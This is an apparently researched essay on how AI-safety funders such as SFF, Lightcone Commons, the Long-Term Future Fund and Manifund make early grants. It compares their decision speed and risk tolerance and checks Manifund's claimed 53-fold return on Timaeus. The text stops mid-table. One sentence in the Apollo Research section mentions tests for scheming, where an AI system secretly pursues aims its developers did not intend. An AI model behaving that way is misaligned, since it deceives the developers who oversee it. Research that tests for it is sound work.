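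A good argument for the overlap is that the fund wants knowledgeable people in both roles, and few people know the field well enough. Someone who has spent the year reading requests for fast funding also starts the full round knowing more about the applicants than a newcomer would.

### From quick money to an entry ticket

In 2022 the programme paid people between rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 24 early grants, which total about $1.7 million and reflect very different tastes. The Language Model Safety Fund received $340,000 in two grants, and the Eugene Math Circle received $30,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that each grant had been chosen by one person and might not fit the fund's long-term vision.

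By February 2025, applicants also needed a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in the full round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept this requirement for 2026. Evaluators can add an applicant without a speculation grant, but they rarely do. Oliver Habryka, who designed the programme with Andrew Critch, said he would not be comfortable telling applicants that the grant was meaningfully optional.

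A speculation grant can be small and still get an organization into the round. In 2025, 20 of the 82 organizations received speculation grants worth a tenth or less of the amount eventually recommended for them. SecureBio received $20,000 early and a recommendation of $754,000, and The Future Society received $10,000 and a recommendation of $336,000. Apart from getting them into the round, such small grants probably made little difference to organizations of that size.

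Another 20 organizations had already received at least half of what the evaluators recommended, and for them the programme still served its original purpose. The table has three entries for research led by a named individual (John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor). Together they had received $540,000 in speculation grants, about 77 per cent of the $698,000 they were due in total. For an independent researcher living on grants, the first payment may therefore be most of the year's income. A speculation grant is not necessarily a recipient's first funding, though. The fund had recommended money for many of the listed organizations before, and RAND, which received $490,000, is a large and long-established research institution.

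*SFF is very suboptimal* complained that applicants had to explain why they needed money quickly even if they did not. The head of SFC replied that this question was optional and on the same form as the main application. That suggests speculation grants are not only for urgent cases, because a programme limited to those would have to ask about urgency. He also said that speculation grants exist to speed up payment, and the fund told speculators that they did not need to drastically change how they chose grants. In practice, speculators now make two decisions at once: whether someone should have money early, and whether 12 evaluators should consider the application at all.

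If an applicant later does well, the fund deducts the entry grant from its recommendation, so the grant costs Tallinn nothing extra; otherwise it costs him the full amount. A speculator with the usual $400,000 could make 40 entry grants of $10,000 each, and an applicant needs a yes from only one of about 40 speculators. This makes it easy for unusual projects to enter, but it screens out few applications for evaluators who already have too much to read. Speculators also decide whether an application belongs in the main round or in one of the themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement that the fund added for 2026.

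Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, the head of SFC reported in his reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*. That is more than the total for all speculation grants in the 2025 table. The timing fits the use of speculation grants to get applicants into the main round, because applications closed on 22 April and speculators had until 6 May to get an applicant in. If most of the money went to the 200 or so applicants in that round, they received about $40,000 each, less than half the 2025 average, though some may also have had grants before April.

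The fund planned to announce its main-round recommendations in September 2026, which would allow the same comparison for these grants. At the 2025 rate, $8 million would produce an excess of about $620,000. The rate could be lower because smaller grants are less likely to exceed a recommendation, or higher because more applicants competing for limited money would leave more of them with no recommendation. Repeating the comparison fairly would therefore require the names and amounts for every applicant with a speculation grant, including those for whom the evaluators recommended nothing.

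### Lightcone's direct grantors

Habryka kept the early payment in Lightcone Commons but dropped the requirement that an application receive one before evaluators can consider it. A funder who wants to move faster can give a budget to a direct grantor, who makes grants alone between rounds. The funder can review each grant, have Lightcone's staff go through a short checklist, or skip checks entirely.

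The next round repays the grantor's budget. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round later allots it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. Habryka describes this as insurance for a project that might get nothing in the round. Repayment depends on how much money the project gets, while at the Survival and Flourishing Fund it also depends on how much good the evaluators think each dollar does. The table compares the effect on a budget after a $50,000 grant:

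| Verdict in the next round | Speculator, with a multiplier of 3 | Lightcone direct grantor |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000, with the first $50,000 worth $33,000 in first dollars | Gains $49,000 | No change |
| $200,000, with the first $50,000 worth $10,000 in first dollars | Loses $20,000 | No change |
| $20,000, all of it as good as the round's best dollar | Gains $10,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| Nothing | Loses $50,000 | Loses $50,000 |

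Beyond these automatic changes at Lightcone, Habryka encourages funders to add money to the budget of a grantor whose choices turn out very well, and to repay part of a grant that nearly succeeded in the round. This is simpler than an impact future and lets funders consider things that no formula includes, such as whether the project would have collapsed without early money, but each funder has to remember to do it.

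Lightcone's grantors can also use the same money more often, because its rounds are meant to be quarterly, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round is about once a year. A direct grantor with $100,000 could in principle give away $400,000 in a year if every round repaid the full amount. Lightcone planned only a limited number of direct grants before its first round, so the arrangement has had little testing.

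Tallinn pays for both the speculation grants and the recommendations that follow them, so at his fund the deduction only moves money between two of his own budgets. Lightcone has several funders, so if others support a project in the round, they can cover part of the repayment and the first funder does not have to bear the whole cost. This removes one of the usual reasons for donors to wait. However, grantors are most likely to be repaid for projects that other funders already like, which makes backing an unknown researcher riskier. Unless funders use their discretion to reward less obvious choices, direct grantors have more reason to fund popular projects early than to find new ones.

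## How fast the money arrives and what speed is worth

People who call a funder fast can mean any of three things. Decision time runs from the application to a yes or no. Payment time runs from the application until the money is in the bank, so it also includes legal checks, the grant agreement and the transfer. Predictability is how closely the actual dates match the ones the funder announced.

A funder can decide on grants quickly but pay them slowly. In June and July 2025, while EA Funds was moving to the Centre for Effective Altruism, its managers kept evaluating applications, but the charities handling the money stopped their checks and payments, as EA Funds (2025) had warned applicants. A researcher approved on 2 June had to wait 60 days before anyone started on the paperwork. After the pause, the Long-Term Future Fund dealt with registered charities first and asked everyone else to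 allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. This made individuals wait behind charities, even though individuals are less likely to have reserves.

Funders also measure speed from different starting points. Manifund says it can pay a grantee in under a week "when needed", but it counts from the regrantor's recommendation. The applicant may already have spent weeks finding and persuading a regrantor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons count from a round's deadline. At Lightcone Commons, someone who applies just before the deadline should hear in two months, and someone who applies just after it in five. If applications arrived evenly, the average wait would be three and a half months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round is annual, so an applicant who just misses the deadline could wait about 17 months for the evaluators' verdict.

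| Route | Clock starts | Promise or target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrant | Regrantor's recommendation | Money in under a week when needed | Promise only |
| Speculation grant | Application | Decision in a week at best, with no fixed limit | Promise only |
| Long-Term Future Fund, rolling applications | Application | Most decisions in 21 days, all in 42 | Median of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023; mean of 54 days over the fund's history to 2023 |
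| Long-Term Future Fund, early 2025 round | Deadline | Decision in 44 days, most money in 74 | Promise only |
| Lightspeed Grants, urgent requests | Application | Decision in 14 days | Met, as Habryka recalls, but some applicants got a final answer later |
| Lightspeed Grants, full round | Opening of the round | Decision in 60 days | Up to a week or two late, as Habryka recalls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | Deadline | Decision in about five months in 2026 | About five months, by one evaluator's account |
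| Lightcone Commons, first round | Deadline | Decision in two months, money within another month | Promise only |
| Open Philanthropy, one programme | Application | Most decisions in eight weeks | Promise only |

### Targets and delays

When the Long-Term Future Fund began taking applications at any time, EA Funds aimed to evaluate most of them within 21 days. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* repeated the website's version of this promise, a decision within six weeks and typically in three. But *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reported a median of 29 days, so more than half of applicants waited longer than three weeks. Bergal warned that the mean of 54 days was very unstable, because a few extremely late answers can change it a lot. Both figures include easy rejections, so applicants with promising but complicated projects probably waited longer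 than the figures suggest.

Bergal took a fair share of the blame. The part-time managers had nobody to hold them to a deadline, and once the fund stopped reviewing applications in rounds, each application had its own deadline to track. Automatic reminders did not solve the problem. One manager observed that ignoring one deadline makes the next easier to ignore. The shortage of money in 2023 slowed the fund further, because managers held some applications while they waited for donations or sought another funder, and thought harder about borderline cases. Bergal apologized to applicants and changed the form to warn that the fund might miss their deadlines.

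The fund was still probably quick by the standards of philanthropy. One experienced fundraiser guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months on average, and that an answer in two months is faster than about 80 per cent of them manage. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, told applicants to its programme for building up the field that it aimed to decide most cases within eight weeks (56 days), almost the same as the small fund's mean. It may not always have met that target, though, as Caleb Parikh said he had heard similar complaints about its delays.

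In 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried funding rounds again, partly to give applicants dates they could rely on. It set a deadline of 15 February, promised decisions by 31 March and expected to pay most of the money by 30 April. Its closure in 2026 added another wait for some people. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* told applicants in August that managers were still considering live applications, but anyone who depended on the transfer to Lightcone Commons could expect nothing before late October.

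The evidence is mixed on whether Lightspeed answered urgent applicants on time. Applications closed on 6 July 2023, and applicants who asked for an urgent grant were supposed to hear within 14 days. In the comments on *Uncommon career advice*, Habryka recalled that all of them did. But on 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, Lightspeed emailed more than 200 of these applicants to say that the time for urgent grants was over and they would have to wait for the full round. It may have written to them earlier too, but for some the definite answer came late. One applicant from Nigeria heard nothing for months because the email with his decision had bounced.

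The speed of speculation grants is harder to assess because decisions have no set deadline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that a speculator can approve a grant a week after the request or wait until 14 days after the round closes to compare all the applicants. Someone who applies ten months before the round closes could therefore be approved within days or almost a year later, and hearing nothing in the meantime does not mean the request was rejected. Habryka nonetheless calls speculation grants by far the fastest way of making funding decisions that he knows of.

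### The case for paying quickly

The argument for speed assumes that applicants who wait too long take other work, that a few months matter while AI is advancing quickly, and that a quick decision is nearly as good as a slow one. All three assumptions are plausible for some applicants, but funders tend to state them as if they held for nearly everyone.

EA Funds says that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job. Bergal's experience offers some support. She thought taking applications at any time had given the Long-Term Future Fund a "pretty big boost", because it could make grants that funders with fixed rounds would have missed. *Uncommon career advice* gives an applicant's view. Its author ran AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that had received money from both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and ran out of money while waiting for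 another decision. By then the author had effectively given up, and would not have continued beyond the next grant even if it had arrived.

Others told the author they had received grants but found the process so unpleasant that they never applied again. Some left their projects or the field. Most of these stories came from people who got in touch after AI Safety Support announced its closure, so they show that delays drive some people away but not how many.

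A large share of Lightspeed's applicants seem to have been content to wait up to 60 days. Lightspeed received about 600 requests, and the 200 or so people who got the July email had asked for an early answer while staying in the full round. Some others may have wanted only an urgent grant. The willingness to wait 60 days is little evidence of whether applicants would have waited five months. Manifund advises leaving yearly budgets to slower funders with more money and using fast grants for things like travel or computing time.

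Small, fast grants also can't start every project. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, points out that many projects need at least a year of funding before they can begin or expand. A founder who has to offer two people a year's salary can't hire either of them with a $10,000 grant, even if it arrives next week.

The second premise depends on how quickly opportunities disappear. In *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025), a Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote that people in AI safety increasingly felt they "might be close to the critical window" for making AI go well. EA Funds cites an essay by Nan Ransohoff arguing that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether there are enough organizations to use the money now on its way. If so, a five-month wait uses up 28 to 42 per cent of that period. Both funds had something to promote, and the Long-Term Future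 Fund was about to stop payments for two months.

Delay does more damage when a project grows in steps. When he launched Lightspeed, Habryka argued that founders can't easily run a small test and then build on it if every application takes months. Suppose a founder applies separately for each of three two-month stages. She finishes seven and a half months after her first application if each decision takes two weeks, but if each takes five months, she needs 21 months and spends 15 of them waiting. A larger grant covering all three stages would avoid most of this delay, but a funder would have to trust her before seeing the results of the first stage.

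A fast-moving field can also be a reason to wait, because within a few months new results may show that a research plan won't work, or another group may publish the same idea. But waiting helps only if someone looks at the new information. The evaluator who criticized the Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that facts and plans change in five months, so a funder may be judging a project that has since changed. Applicants can also learn a lot about their plans by starting work, but they need money to start.

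### Whether a slow decision is a better one

Extra time improves a decision only if the funder uses it to learn something. At the Long-Term Future Fund, much of the delay came from queues, missed deadlines and lack of money, none of which helped the fund understand applications better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators do spend time meeting and arguing, but the fund expected only about 30 hours of work from each of them in 2026, so their reading could still be rushed even in a five-month process.

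A funder that decides faster by checking less may choose worse projects, but it can still start more good ones. Suppose a careful funder and a quick funder each approve ten projects, and six of the careful funder's are good, compared with five of the quick funder's. If a fifth of the careful funder's grantees have taken other work before it decides, it starts 4.8 good projects on average, slightly fewer than the quick funder.

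But the careful funder still has the money for the two grantees who left. If other good applicants are waiting, it can fund them and do better than the faster funder. Speed is therefore worth more when money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, as EA Funds expects in the next few years. During the 2023 funding shortage, the Long-Term Future Fund was turning down people its managers wanted to support, so losing an applicant mattered less because another was usually waiting. The applicants who leave first may also be the best, because they get the best job offers, which would strengthen the case for speed.

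A funder could decide quickly on a small grant and take longer over a larger one. Speculation grants and Lightcone's direct grants both allow this. *Uncommon career advice* objects to giving a project less than it needs "to see how it goes" and then being disappointed. That objection is fair if the first grant pays for half a project, but weaker if it pays in full for something small, such as a two-month pilot.

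### A researcher with two months of savings

Suppose a researcher has left her job, has $6,000 and spends $3,000 a month. She has a job offer that she must answer within three weeks. She thinks she has a one in four chance of a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about that share of the applications it fully evaluated in 2023 and early 2024.

If the funder decides in two weeks, she hears before she has to answer the employer. A rejection costs her about $1,400 in living expenses, and she can take the job. If she gets the grant and the payment takes another week, she starts the project with almost $4,000 left.

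If the funder takes five months to decide and another month to pay, she needs $18,000 to get through the wait, three times what she has. If she turns down the job, she has a three in four chance of being $9,000 in debt after five months, with no grant. Most people would take the job. The funder might then approve her application and find that she no longer wants to leave. A researcher with rich parents could afford to wait, so slow funding also favours people who already have access to money.

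The five-month wait for a decision would have done much less harm if she had applied before leaving her old job. She could have kept her salary until the announced decision date and then resigned or stayed. Her project would have started later, but she would have risked none of her savings. This plan works only if she knows the date in advance and trusts the funder to keep to it.

### When a fast promise does harm

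Suppose the funder promises a decision in two weeks and sends nothing. After three weeks the researcher has to reply to the employer. If she turns down the job because the funder's email might arrive tomorrow, and it arrives five months later, she ends up in the same debt as with the slow funder. A reliable slow funder would have told her on the first day that she needed another income, so she could have accepted the job or looked for temporary work while she still had two months of savings.

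A fund's median and mean response times don't show how long an individual applicant might wait. Suppose a fund answers four out of five applications in exactly 29 days and the fifth in 154 days. Its median is 29 days and its mean is 54. The Long-Term Future Fund published the same two figures, though its median and mean covered different periods. An applicant to the hypothetical fund who has heard nothing by day 30 will wait another four months, but she can't learn that from either average. *Uncommon career advice* makes a similar complaint that an applicant still waiting five days after the median doesn't know whether the answer is late or whether a reminder would seem rude. It favors being told 90 days and getting an answer in 85 over being told 30 and getting one in 35.

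A psychotherapist who applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, another fund run by EA Funds, could not leave his clients suddenly, so he stopped taking new ones in case he got the grant. The fund had told him in an automatic message to expect a decision before his deadline of 24 November. By his account, no decision came, and the fund then missed two further dates it had promised him in December. On 30 January it told him it was interested in making a grant. The fund apologized, blaming a staff shortage and a recommendation more complicated than his original proposal. If it had told him at the start to expect a four-month wait, he would not have turned away income so early.

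*Uncommon career advice* argues that every funder should set a firm date for decisions, and its author would withdraw an application the day after that date passed. It also proposes replacing rolling applications with fixed rounds, so that applicants and donors would both know when the money was going out. Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund's side replied that a significant fraction of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick answers, and that some applications take much longer to evaluate than others. In a single round, simple requests wait for difficult ones, and the funder may have to reject a good but complicated project because time has run out.

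The author's answer was to have separate services for urgent and ordinary requests, since using one form for both made it impossible to give anyone a useful date. Lightcone Commons handles both on one platform. Habryka hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks, while the quarterly round decides the rest. The Transformative AI Fund still takes rolling applications but has so far declined to name a response time, because EA Funds did not want to publish one it could not yet stand behind. EA Funds warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. Until the fund publishes its response times, applicants with little savings would be wise to keep another source of income.

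## Risk tolerance and what became of the organizations funded

Fast funders also say they accept more risk than large foundations. EA Funds, for example, wants the Transformative AI Fund's money to be "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". "Risk" can mean that the work may fail, that the applicant has no degree, publications or earlier projects, or that the project may do harm. A funder can have good reasons to tolerate failure and inexperience without having any to tolerate harm.

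### What hits-based giving can justify

Hits-based giving is the usual reason for tolerating failure. Suppose a fund makes 20 grants of $50,000, or $1 million in all. Nineteen achieve nothing, but one does as much good as $3 million of ordinary grants, so the fund has still tripled the value of its donors' money. If it had funded only projects that would probably succeed, it would have made none of these grants.

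The argument also supports backing people without credentials, provided the first grant is small. Suppose one in ten unknown applicants is very good and nobody can tell which. Ten grants of $10,000 cost $100,000 and may reveal the good applicant, and a larger funder can then give that person $500,000. Without the small grants, the larger funder would have to risk $5 million to fund all ten, and would more likely fund none.

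The Long-Term Future Fund's managers sometimes described such bets openly. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants, one manager recommended $80,000 for Logan Strohl, who was developing a way to help researchers make progress on questions too vague to study by ordinary methods. The manager thought the project would very probably produce little value but had some chance of helping many future alignment researchers. In the same report, Adam Gleave recommended $60,000 for a year of independent research by Adam Shimi, whose earlier papers, in another branch of computer science, had only six citations. Without a strong track record to judge by, Gleave was reassured that Shimi had finished a doctorate and that Evan Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week.

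Harm is different because a grant that does harm can cost far more than the money spent on it. If a grant costs c, has a chance p of a success worth V, and has a chance q of doing harm worth H, then

expected gain = pV − qH − c

In the example above, each grant has a 1 in 20 chance of being worth $3 million, so the expected gain is $150,000 less the $50,000 cost, or $100,000. If each grant also has a 1 in 20 chance of doing $2 million of harm, the expected gain falls to zero. If the possible harm is $4 million, the fund does $100,000 of net harm per grant on average, even though just as many grants succeed.

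Hits-based giving concerns how likely a grant is to succeed and how valuable success would be. It doesn't help a funder estimate how likely the grant is to cause harm or how bad that harm would be. A funder may still decide that a small risk of harm is worth taking, but it has to justify that separately. Most of the people who would be harmed are also not donors, and the donors agreed to risk only their own money.

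The same alignment research can often bring both large benefits and large harms. A better understanding of how AI models learn could help developers make them safe, but it could also help them build more powerful models sooner. Timaeus acknowledged this risk in its 2023 launch announcement and promised to set up ways to manage it. Its proposal on Manifund included an assessment of whether its research could speed up AI development. The assessment was to be confidential, which is sensible for research that might be dangerous but means donors can't check it.

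Richardson (2025) had a similar worry about a $200,000 regrant from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He discussed it in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote soon after joining Manifund's staff. The regrant paid for the pilot of a new benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, so hard questions with known answers may help them make models more capable. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had exclusive access to all but a reserved portion of it. Epoch's new proposal was confidential, so Richardson couldn't tell who would own the benchmark or what it would test, and he couldn't settle either question from Epoch's strong reputation as a research group. The grant might still have been a good one.

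### From small grants to larger organizations

Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to rank its regrants in hindsight, and presented those ranked first to fifth and eighth as its top hits. These six entries cover seven recipients because Manifund counts Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom as one entry.

| Recipient | Regrants | Date | Other funders named | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving | Merged into Resolution |
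| Robert Long | $7,200 | October 2023 | Macroscopic and Longview, for Eleos AI | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | July 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, two others | Google DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | July 2023 | None | Leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | January 2024 | None | Standard test in its subfield |
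| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving | Five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | August to December 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 40 people |

Together they received about $741,000, or 15 per cent of the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors have given away. Nearly half of the $741,000 went to Apollo, which already had other funders.

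#### Timaeus

Timaeus began as a six-month project to test an idea called developmental interpretability. Neural networks sometimes change abruptly during training, and the researchers hoped to understand a model by detecting these changes and studying the structures that formed. They admitted nobody yet knew how common such changes were. Four Manifund regrantors paid for the work. Hubinger gave the most, and the others were Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch.

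In its October 2023 launch post, the group said it could use another $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that autumn, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Coefficient Giving granted it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The smaller grant is probably the $1,557,000 for operating expenses listed in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants the foundation published under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

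In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, formed a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). It soon changed its name to Resolution. Four of the seven founding team members Resolution lists came from Timaeus, but the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who had been the institute's chief scientist.

Coefficient Giving has confirmed the $160 million commitment to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". However, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution, which grew partly out of regrants, plans to make its own regrants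 from a small budget within the base grant.

Tracing the money is easier than judging the research. Richardson concluded in 2025 that Timaeus had shown its approach was worth pursuing, and mentioned many papers and talks at three leading AI companies, but he called his own understanding of the field shallow.

Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, told Manifund that the first grant let the team start months earlier. He was also fairly sure that having public backers helped it win later grants. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised the later money anyway, though he was glad it hadn't had to rely on doing so.

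#### Robert Long, Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom

Robert Long was already a leading expert on whether AI systems could be conscious when Joel Becker gave him $7,200. He had research ideas and contacts at AI companies but was unsure whether to ask them for help. The money paid for five weeks of research that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI. It carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the first that a developer had officially commissioned for a leading AI model. If Long had spent those five weeks applying for jobs, an offer could have changed his plans, so the grant may have had a large effect, but he might also have founded Eleos AI while working elsewhere.

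Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, to develop a game, but later dropped the game and built open-source tools for examining the inside of AI models. Bloom had been doing independent research for six months when a $25,000 regrant paid for six more. He released SAE Lens, a software library that helps researchers break a model's internal activity into parts they can interpret, and worked with Google DeepMind on a related project. He later worked with Neuronpedia. Free software may not bring in a steady income even when it is popular. In August 2025, Neel Nanda gave another $7,000 or so to support the library and related projects, according to Manifund's index.

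#### Apollo Research

Apollo opened in May 2023 with eight people and built early tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave it $335,000 in regrants between August and December 2023, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided about $2 million. The regrants were about 14 per cent of the total. They may have helped Apollo grow faster, but they were not its first funding, and the larger funders had already taken most of the risk.

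Few of these successes came from people with no record. Hubinger knew Hoogland's work from mentoring him, Long was an established expert, and Bloom had already done six months of independent research. The $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia was closer to a bet on a stranger. Regrantors are supposed to have the advantage of knowing applicants, so relying on that knowledge was reasonable. But these cases are better evidence that regrantors can spot good people they already know something about than that funders should back applicants nobody can vouch for.

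#### New groups at the Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds says the Long-Term Future Fund was the first to support some organizations, but does not name them. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* names seven grantees that stood out to Asya Bergal, including the AI safety group that David Krueger started at the University of Cambridge, the training programme SERI MATS and the prediction market company Manifold Markets. She does not say what each did with the money or whether the fund was their first supporter.

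Krueger's group was new in 2021, so the Long-Term Future Fund's grant of up to $200,000 that year was probably among its first outside funding. The grant paid for researchers and also for computing power, because the laboratory he was joining had only about two graphics processors per student. The fund's managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support him too, and arranged for the first $120,000 of that support to go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. This let them commit early, and they might end up paying only $80,000. Gleave's main worry was that Krueger could use the money for a student the Long-Term Future Fund would not have chosen.

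SERI MATS, now called MATS, had apparently reached its tenth round by May 2026, when Nanda made a regrant for a project labelled "MATS 10.0". The Long-Term Future Fund is also indirectly connected to Timaeus through MATS, where Hubinger mentored Hoogland.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund puts a price on its success with Timaeus by asking what the donors would have earned if it had been a startup and their donations had bought shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its donors in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, so

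$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

On this basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to about $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one regrant more than pays back the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting.

The calculation, as Manifund states, treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the organization's impact each year. If that fraction is one-tenth, the 2023 donations would value Timaeus at about $6 million, and the 2026 grant would value its part of Resolution at $320 million, 53 times as much. Any other fraction would give the same ratio.

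Manifund uses this method because a donor who finds a good nonprofit early gains little extra influence, whereas investors who pick good companies early end up with more money to invest. It would like donors to pay attention to who funded a project first, since many funds can point to a famous grantee that they supported only once it was safe. It also hopes to create impact markets, in which later funders would buy the credit for a successful project from its early donors, who could then fund something else. The 53-fold figure shows how large such a reward might be.

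#### Later donations as value

The calculation's main flaw is that it treats the money an organization receives as a measure of the good it does. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, whereas a grant is what a donor pays for work that may fail. If Resolution had needed $320 million for the same research, Manifund's return would have doubled by this calculation, even though the research would have been worse value for money.

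Resolution says that all its research bets could fail. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving, a well-informed funder, has great confidence in the team, which is useful evidence about the people the regrantors chose. But Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, and one funder's estimate is weak evidence of an organization's value.

#### Shares that nobody held

The regrantors own nothing that they could sell for $7.6 million, so Timaeus has not paid back any of the regranting budget in cash. Even as an imaginary investment, the result depends heavily on choices in the calculation:

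| Change to Manifund's calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with half of Resolution | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Credit Timaeus with a tenth of Resolution | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Count only the $108 million base grant | 36-fold | $5.15 million |
| Let donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 each buy a fifth of the shares | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

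Manifund calls its 20 per cent figure conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus. But if only the guaranteed $108 million is counted, the stake would be worth slightly less than the $5.2 million it is supposed to repay.

The last row allows for dilution. When a company sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it. If donors buy a fraction s of the organization in each of the three years after 2023, the 2023 donors keep (1 − s)³ of their original fraction. If s is one-fifth, they keep about 51 per cent. Manifund's calculation leaves out dilution, so the early donors do better in it than most startup investors would. The 2023 donors' stake would fall below $5.2 million if each later year's donors bought more than about 12 per cent.

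The calculation also ignores what would have happened without the regrants. If Timaeus's contribution to Resolution is worth $32 million, the regrants are worth $5.2 million only if they raised the chance of that contribution by about 16 percentage points. If Timaeus would almost certainly have found other money within a few months, the regrants had a smaller effect. Manifund argues that months can be very valuable, and cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates its own research. A good estimate would value the months saved and the regrantors' endorsements, instead of crediting the regrants with a share of everything that happened later.

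If early donors deserve credit for whatever follows, the Long-Term Future Fund could claim some of Manifund's credit. The fund had supported MATS before Timaeus existed, and much of Hubinger's reason for backing Hoogland came from MATS. The fund also supported Manifold Markets, whose co-founder Austin Chen launched Manifund's regranting programme.

#### Choosing the winner afterwards

Manifund can fairly compare one great success with the cost of the whole programme only if its other grants did no serious harm. A venture capital fund does not need this assumption when one company repays all the fund's investors, because the fund cannot lose more on any other company than it invested. Hits-based giving also depends on the assumption but cannot support it.

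A success chosen in hindsight is weaker evidence that the regrantors have good judgement or that next year's programme will do as well. Manifund's regrantors have supported 201 projects. If each project had an independent 1 in 200 chance of becoming a great success, regardless of who chose it, the chance of at least one great success would be about 63 per cent. To tell skill from luck, donors would need to know how often other funders' early grants were as successful.

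Manifund nonetheless writes that looking at a few successes "can prove the value of our program". A few successes could prove this only if someone had measured how much good they did and how much of it would have happened anyway.

A reader of Manifund's post suggested a simpler way to reward early donors. If a small fund gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives the project $500,000, Coefficient would send $50,000 of that back to the small fund. The small fund would get money for its next grant, and nobody would need to decide how much credit it deserved for the project's later success. Lightcone Commons' direct grants already work roughly this way, but only for projects that succeed in its own rounds.

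### Reviews that include disappointments

Richardson reviewed three regrants he liked and three he thought fitted the programme badly. His favourites were Timaeus, ChinaTalk and a 2024 survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech, which together had received about $189,000 from regrantors. The other three had received $550,000, more than a sixth of what Manifund's regrantors had given away by that spring.

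Besides the Epoch benchmark, the poor fits were a new publication and a young policy group. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication the center was starting, now called AI Frontiers, and later became its editor-in-chief. Richardson pointed out that a donor who likes the center's work can give to it directly, while a donor who gives Hendrycks a budget presumably wants him to find other projects. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only two weeks old and suggested that Manifund instead discuss his $190,000 grant to the WMDP benchmark, which was similar but had had more time to show results. A year later, Manifund included WMDP among its top hits, so a regrant that is a poor example of finding neglected projects can still fund useful work.

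Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson worried that its leaders lacked the experience to manage its rapid growth, so more money might not solve its main problem. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few effective policy groups in the European Union and couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Chen noticed that the poor fits tended to be large grants from one very busy regrantor to an organization that already had plenty of money.

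These criticisms concern how regrantors used the programme, and Chen said he was not calling the grants bad. The review came too early to show whether AI Frontiers or SaferAI had succeeded. Leech's survey, one of Richardson's favourites, was a partial disappointment. It came out as planned but received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the 2023 edition, and Leech never produced a polished version for policymakers, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund. Nanda, who had helped pay for the survey, thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

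#### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018 and 2019

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the fund more systematically and from the outside. He covered the November 2018 and April 2019 grant rounds, after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with the grant's purpose. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

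| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
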